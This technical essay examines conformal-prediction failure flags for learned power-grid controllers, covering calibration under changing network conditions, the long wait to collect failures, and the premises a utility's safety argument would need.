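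The method needs controllers that choose actions at random with known probabilities. It caps the retrained controller's probability of each action at β times the safe controller's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the safe controller makes a large regulator step 1% of the time and the retrained controller makes one 20% of the time. With β = 5, the cap is 5%, and after rescaling the combined controller makes the large step 5.9% of the time. Raising β lets the combined controller move further from the safe controller's behaviour and closer to the retrained controller's.

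To choose β, the program reweights the old cases by how much more or less likely each action would be under the combined controller. It then raises β from a small value until the estimated loss, with an allowance for the worst possible new case, would exceed α. The expected loss is then at most α plus a term for how much the choice of β depends on any single calibration case. This bound holds on average over situations and calibration sets. The theorem assumes exact weights, but only approximate weights were available in the experiments.

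In a test on designing artificial sequences modelled on proteins, more than 80% of the uncontrolled program's proposals soon broke the constraints. The method kept the violation rate near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled program, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. No utility would accept such a high limit, but in this test a violation meant only a failed proposal.

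Control over a whole day is harder to handle because the theorem assumes that the mix of situations does not depend on the controller, whereas each regulator step affects the next voltage. An engineer could treat the day's 24 hourly actions as one large action, but the ratios then multiply. If the new controller is 1.2 times as likely as the safe one to take each action, it is about 80 times as likely to take all 24. A few old days would then get most of the weight, so unless the new controller is very similar to the safe one, the utility has to collect new days of calibration data.

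## Infrastructure whose conditions keep changing

The utility chooses when to retrain, but it does not choose when many other changes happen. Households connect solar panels and car chargers, transformers wear out, and operators switch lines in and out during repairs. Each of these changes can break the exchangeability that the voltage flag's guarantee requires.

### Changes that a known variable can absorb

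An engineer can handle some changes by conditioning on a known variable, for example by setting a separate threshold for storms. This works only if the calibration set contains enough cases with the same value of that variable.

| What changes | Known variable | Past cases with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Daily and yearly cycles | Hour, month, temperature | Many, after a year or two |
| Network layout | Position of each switch | Many for common layouts only |
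| New loads and generators | Connected capacity | None while capacity keeps growing |
| Ageing equipment | Age, but not actual wear | None |
| Rare weather | Weather forecast | Few or none |
| Software | Version number | None on the day of an update |

Cyclical changes are the easiest to handle because they repeat. *Mobility Safe Adaptive Reserve Certification* (2026), which deals with backup power for critical buildings, warns that a margin calibrated once can be too small in a later season of high demand. Calibrating separately for each season helps. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) tested weather forecasts up to ten days ahead with a coverage target of 90%. At ten days, coverage in the worst season was 2.1 percentage points off target when each location had a single calibration, and 1.3 points off when each location had one for every season.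 Calibrating on only the latest 90 days was worse, at 4.7 points off, probably because the threshold then lags behind the seasons.

Calibration can also depend on the hour of the day. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025), an ordinary conformal correction widened forecast ranges for renewable generation by the same small amount at every hour. The baseline methods were well off their 80% target in the early morning and evening. A version that gave more weight to calibration cases from similar conditions could narrow many of the already wide midday ranges and still meet the target.

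Network layouts also recur, but ten switches allow 1,024 of them. If operators use only 20 of these equally often, and one failure occurs every 100 days, collecting 19 failures for each layout would take 104 years. Data on rare weather also takes a long time to collect. *An adaptive grey box model for nearly zero energy building* (2026) reports that a heating controller coped with a cold snap when engineers fitted its model to past days with similar weather, while the comparison methods failed. This approach requires records of similar days.

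Growth and ageing are harder to handle because they never return to an earlier value. The utility may know how much solar capacity it has connected, but if that amount is a record, it has no past data on how the controller performs at that level. Two transformers of the same age can also differ in wear, which nobody measures directly.

If a software update changes only the monitor, an engineer can recompute the scores for recorded days and recalibrate the same afternoon. If it changes the controller, the recorded days no longer show what the controller would do. If a manufacturer updates the solar inverters in people's homes, the utility may not hear about it.

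### Coverage in forecasts of prices and load

Most measurements of coverage on real energy data come from forecasting. An early study, *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran et al., 2022), forecast the next day's hourly electricity prices in France throughout 2019, with a target coverage of 90%. The fixed method's ranges were too wide and covered more than 90% of prices, because its calibration data included high price peaks that were rare in 2019. Updating the calibration data every day reduced the excess. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) gave the narrowest ranges of the methods with correct coverage.

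In a failure flag calibrated on good days, excess coverage means that the threshold is too high. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms than the utility was willing to accept, but misses more failures.

In autumn 2021, rising gas and carbon prices made French electricity much more expensive and volatile. *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts for 2020 and 2021. None of the uncorrected models reached its target coverage after September 2021, and a conformal correction with daily updates fell short both before and after. Retraining the forecasting model up to the day before each calibration case restored coverage for the earlier, calmer period and reduced the later shortfall. Combining several step sizes for adaptive conformal inference (ACI) reduced that shortfall further but did not eliminate it. Averaging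 many such forecasts, with weights based on recent performance, made coverage considerably more robust.

Adaptive methods can look better than this under simulated shifts. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the coverage of split conformal prediction fell to about 84% after an abrupt shift, below the 90% target, while ACI stayed near 90% at every step size tested. A single abrupt shift is probably easier to adapt to than months of instability.

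Forecasts of British electricity prices can have the right overall coverage and still be wrong in other ways. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, forecast all 8,759 hourly day-ahead prices of 2025. They corrected a neural network's 90% ranges using either a fixed calibration on the second half of 2024 or a rolling calibration on the latest 60 days. They also tested a *quantile forest*, which builds its ranges from past prices in similar conditions, and a combination of the neural network, the forest and a standard statistical model. Range widths and prices are in pounds per megawatt-hour.

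| Method | Coverage, all hours | Average width | Coverage, prices above £150 | Coverage, prices above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51% | 12% |
| With fixed conformal correction | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51% | 12% |
| With rolling conformal correction | 90.0% | 34.1 | 55% | 19% |
| Quantile forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 76% | 71% |
| Combination of three models | 90.0% | 32.8 | 79% | 65% |

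The rolling correction hit its overall target exactly, yet it covered only 10 of the 52 hours with prices above £200. The guarantee allows this, because a 90% range may miss 876 hours a year, which could include all 52. Testing only hours chosen for their high prices is also harsh, because even a perfect forecaster's misses would be concentrated among the extremes. But the forest covered 37 of the 52 hours with ranges only slightly wider, so most of the neural network's misses were avoidable. The conformal correction moved the limits by the same amount at every hour, so it added no information about when a spike was coming.

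At a target of 80%, the uncorrected network covered 77.8%, and the rolling correction was more useful than the fixed one. The rolling correction covered 80.1% with an average interval width of £24.6, while the fixed correction covered 84.8% with a width of £26.6.

*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) used data in which utilisation rose in mid-May, after about 61% of the training period. A model based on decision trees produced ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes, but they contained only 63% to 82% in three forecasting tasks. An online correction raised this to 87% to 88%. At the 24-hour horizon, a neural network's ranges were twice as wide as the tree model's (10.9 kilowatts instead of 5.4). The correction widened the neural network's ranges to 12.6 kilowatts but changed their coverage by less than one percentage point.

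A method with good average coverage can also make several errors in a row. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* compared six adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hourly readings of electricity demand in New South Wales, about six weeks of data from the 1990s. All six had similar coverage, from 92.7% to 95.0%, but their longest runs of errors ranged from one reading to seven, or three and a half hours. One method's ranges had an infinite average width because at least one of them was unlimited.

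### From forecasts to handovers

Some controllers use conformal ranges to plan more cautiously. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for vehicle charging, and *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach for 24/7 Carbon-Free Data Center Operation* (2025) does it for scheduling data-centre work. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) applies conformal prediction to heating and cooling in four building cases. Its controller kept average comfort violations within preset limits, and with a limit of 5% it used 11% to 30% less energy than the default controllers. In all three papers, the ranges change the controller's actions, but no flag takes the controller out of service.

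*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (Taghieh and Park, 2026) comes closer to a flag. The paper simulates a three-generator grid whose frequency should stay within 0.5 hertz of its normal value. The controller predicts the frequency from recorded data and adds a conformal margin for prediction error. If the prediction stays within the limits even after allowing for this margin, the controller certifies that the next reading, 19 milliseconds later, will be safe.

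Each simulated disturbance counts as one case. With 41 cases for calibration and a target of 95%, the margin held throughout 38 of 42 test cases (90.5%). Four or more misses would happen by chance about 19% of the time, so this result is consistent with the target. The controller issued certificates at 47% of instants, and no violation followed any of them. A constant margin held in all 42 cases but was too wide for the controller to certify anything.

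Whether a layout is new does not determine whether the margin will hold. When Taghieh and Park simulated a fault that permanently disconnected a particular line, four certificates in a row were wrong, and the frequency deviated by up to 0.64 hertz. The calibration conditions included outages of that line, but only without a fault or with the line soon restored. A utility that conditioned on "this line is out" would therefore have treated the new case as familiar. Yet no certificate failed after the loss of a different line whose outage appeared nowhere in the training or calibration data.

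An engineer could treat a missing certificate as a failure flag, but Taghieh and Park do not connect it to a fallback. Their program also takes about a second per decision, roughly 50 times longer than live use allows.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) describes a system that does trigger a more reliable method. Grid operators want to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every possible outage takes too long, so they use a quick estimate as a score and skip the full calculation for outages that look safe. Manoharan set a limit of 15% on the share of skipped outages that would cause an overload.

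On two of three public test grids, a threshold calibrated on past conditions failed as the load rose. Of the outages it skipped, 50% to 86% would have caused overloads. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) could not get that share much below 50% on the largest grid. Under stress, the quick estimate predicted no overload for 97% of a group of outages that would all have caused one, and no threshold can separate cases with the same score.

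Manoharan's solution is to take a new random sample of outages at every decision and run the full calculation on them. The program skips other outages only as far as this sample supports the 15% limit with 90% confidence, which takes at least 15 sampled outages without an overload. On the largest grid, 1.1% of the outages the program skipped would have caused overloads, compared with 67% for the historical threshold. The program ran the full calculation for 47% of outages. When a cost-minimising controller replaced the usual one on another grid, the overload rate among skipped outages was 4.3%, but the program had to check 84% of outages.

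This method works under any change in conditions because the calibration cases come from the present moment. It is possible only because a computer can calculate the effect of an outage without causing one. The result is only as accurate as the model used for the full calculation. A 15% limit is also much weaker than the usual rule that no single outage may cause an overload.

Zhang's simulated low-voltage grid, where an optimisation program took over from a learned controller, is still the closest match to the voltage example. There appears to be no published case of a conformal flag switching a real grid, building or data centre from a learned controller to a fallback. The learned controllers are still at an early stage. *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Voltage Control* (2025) tested one without a conformal flag on power measurements from an operating distribution grid, and it kept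 voltage deviations lower than a conventional controller did. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) says that standard reinforcement learning lacks the safety guarantees that critical cooling plants need.

### The wait for failures

At the voltage example's rate of one failure in 100 days, even a utility willing to go first would need 5.2 years to collect 19 failures and 16 years to collect 59. Few controllers run unchanged for that long. In *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control*, Zanetti, Blum and colleagues (2026) describe running a predictive controller in a large office building from 2020 to 2025 as "uncommonly long". At the same failure rate, the nineteenth failure would have come at about the time that project ended. A better controller makes the wait longer, since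 19 failures take 52 years at one failure in 1,000 days.

As the network changes, old failures become a poorer guide to new ones. Suppose failures are independent and 100 days apart, and each year of age moves their score distribution a fixed total variation distance further from today's. Under the drift formula of Barber and colleagues with equal weights, the miss rate can then increase by up to the yearly drift multiplied by the length of the record in years. The table adds this increase to the miss rate for a threshold set at the lowest recorded failure score.

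| Failures on record | Years of records | Miss rate, no drift | Upper limit, drift of 0.01 a year | Upper limit, drift of 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10% | 12% | 22% |
| 19 | 5.2 | 5% | 10% | 31% |
| 59 | 16.2 | 1.7% | 18% | 82% |

A longer record helps at first because a single failure matters less, but it eventually hurts because the oldest failures are out of date. With a drift of 0.05 a year, the best choice is seven or eight failures, and the worst-case limit on the miss rate is still 22%. Waiting for more failures can't lower that limit to 5%. The real miss rate could be much lower, but a utility that wanted to promise 5% would need some other reason to believe it.

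### Shortcuts

Calibrating on near-misses instead of failures may not shorten data collection. Suppose the voltage falls below 0.96 on one day in ten and below 0.95, the real limit, on one day in 100. In 190 days, the utility could collect 19 days below 0.96 and set a threshold that misses 5% of such days. But only a tenth of those days are failures, so the monitor could meet the 5% target and still miss half of the failures. Ruling that out without further assumptions requires a miss rate of 0.5%, which takes 199 near-misses. Collecting them would take about five and a half years, slightly longer than collecting 19 failures.

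Calibrating on near-misses saves time if serious cases tend to score at least as high as mild ones, because the miss rate for failures is then no higher than for near-misses. This assumption is plausible for gradual overloads but less plausible for a voltage regulator that jams, since the network may go from normal to failure without a near-miss in between. Three or four real failures could show that the assumption is wrong, but they could do little to confirm it.

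Simulation can produce 59 failures in an afternoon, and the engineer can model the solar panels expected next year. The guarantee then covers only failures drawn from the simulator. If a tenth of real failures have causes missing from the simulator, and the monitor misses all of them, a 5% miss rate in simulation becomes 14.5% in operation.

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Risk-Controlled Identification of Abnormal Parametric Changes*, Basora, Demange-Chryst and colleagues calibrated a fault detector for rocket-engine valves entirely on simulated data, then tested it after a modest change in the mix of simulated cases. Its miss rate was 20% on test data of the same kind and 27% on the changed mix, while its false alarm rate was 6% on both. For one type of fault, misses rose from 51% to 69%. The overall miss rate stayed within the permitted 30%, but only after they had excluded two types of fault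 that the detector could hardly tell from normal operation. They say the detector needs validation on real data, and new thresholds, before anyone uses it.

Manoharan's sampling suggests that it would be better to run the simulator on today's network than to build a fixed library of failures. Every morning, the utility could simulate the day under many possible patterns of cloud and demand. This would account for known changes, such as a new layout, but not for errors in the simulator.

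Pooling sites shortens the wait without relying on a simulator. Ten similar networks would have 19 failures in 190 days, but the 5% would be an average over all ten, and a single network could do much worse. Failures at several sites caused by the same storm also count for less than the same number of separate failures. A period of 190 days starting in April contains no winter, so the pool should cover at least a year, which would include about 36 failures. For networks with similar equipment and customers, pooling is probably the best of the shortcuts, because it makes the record more recent as well as larger.

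The remaining option is to calibrate only on good days. Limiting false alarms to 5% takes as few as 19 good days, and even 199 take less than seven months to collect, so the utility can recalibrate after every major change. This removes the wait, but the flag no longer has a guarantee on missed failures. The utility can still count how many failures the flag catches, but a year of counts is weak evidence. If the flag catches four out of four, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 53%.

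### The safety argument for the voltage controller

Suppose the utility has its 19 failures and wants to persuade a regulator that the flag makes the learned controller safe enough to use. Its argument would require five premises.

1. Future days resemble the calibration days.
2. The records correctly show on which days the learned controller failed or would have failed.
3. An average miss rate is what matters.
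4. The flag comes early enough for a handover to work.
5. The rule-based controller then keeps the voltage within its limits.

If all five hold, the voltage ends outside its limits on at most 5% of the days when the learned controller would have failed.

A regulator could accept the mathematics and still reject the first premise as plainly false, because the utility approved thousands of solar connections while it was collecting the 19 failures. The premise is also least believable for failures. A controller tends to fail in conditions that its training did not cover, so new failures will often come from new conditions. Competent engineers also fix the cause of each failure they find, so the calibration set may consist of failures that won't happen again. The utility could not discover the mistake quickly, since the shift test described earlier might take decades when it uses only failures.

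The utility can reasonably reply that the theorem requires only the scores to be exchangeable, not everything about the days. If the score is a forecast of how close the voltage will come to its limit, a failure caused by car chargers and one caused by electric heating can look much the same. Some conditions are also quite stable. In the weather study, coverage with one calibration per location stayed within 0.9 percentage points of its target in every test year from 2019 to 2021, with no steady drift. The utility also knows the dates of many changes, so it can declare the guarantee void after each one and use the rule-based controller until it has recalibrated.

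This reply is convincing for false alarms, because the utility can collect enough good days between one major change and the next. It is much less convincing for missed failures. If a major change happens once a year, the utility has three or four failures to calibrate on, and the lowest miss rate it can promise is 20% to 25%. To promise less, it has to keep using failures from before the change and rely on its engineers' argument that the score still means the same thing. That argument may be good, but it comes from knowledge of the network, not from conformal prediction. The comparison with weather is also generous, because networks get new equipment and the atmosphere does not. Outside conditions can change too, as in 2021, when the French forecasts fell short because of gas and carbon prices that no network operator controlled.

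The second premise is fragile because the threshold depends on a single day, the failure with the lowest score. Suppose a broken sensor reports low voltage on a quiet day that scores lower than 90% of good days. If the utility records that day as a failure, the monitor will flag about 90% of good days. Leaving real failures out of the records is more dangerous. If meters at the substation do not register low voltage at the far end of a line, the records will lack some of the failures that were hardest to detect, and the threshold will be too high. After a successful handover, the records also do not show whether the learned controller would have failed.

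The third premise depends on who bears the risk. Even if conditions stay the same, the threshold in use has a 38% chance of missing more than 5% of failures. The average miss rate also counts a brief voltage dip the same as a blackout, and it doesn't measure storms separately. A regulator who cares mainly about blackouts in storms should reject this premise even if the other four are true.

A changing network affects the fourth premise too. In the earlier example, the utility had five and a half minutes for a handover. If new solar panels make the voltage fall by 0.005 a minute instead of 0.004 when clouds arrive, only four minutes remain. A monitor calibrated to give five minutes' notice could still raise its flag on time by the old definition, but the handover would come too late.

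The fifth premise is less safe than it seems, because engineers' years of experience with the rule-based controller come from the old network. Its delays suit voltages that change slowly, and the same solar panels that cause the learned controller to fail may also make the fallback less reliable. Modest weaknesses in the last two premises can matter more than the calibrated error rate. If the monitor misses 5% of failures, 10% of its correct flags come too late, and the rule-based controller fails after 10% of the timely handovers, then the voltage leaves its limits on 23% of the days when the learned controller would have failed.
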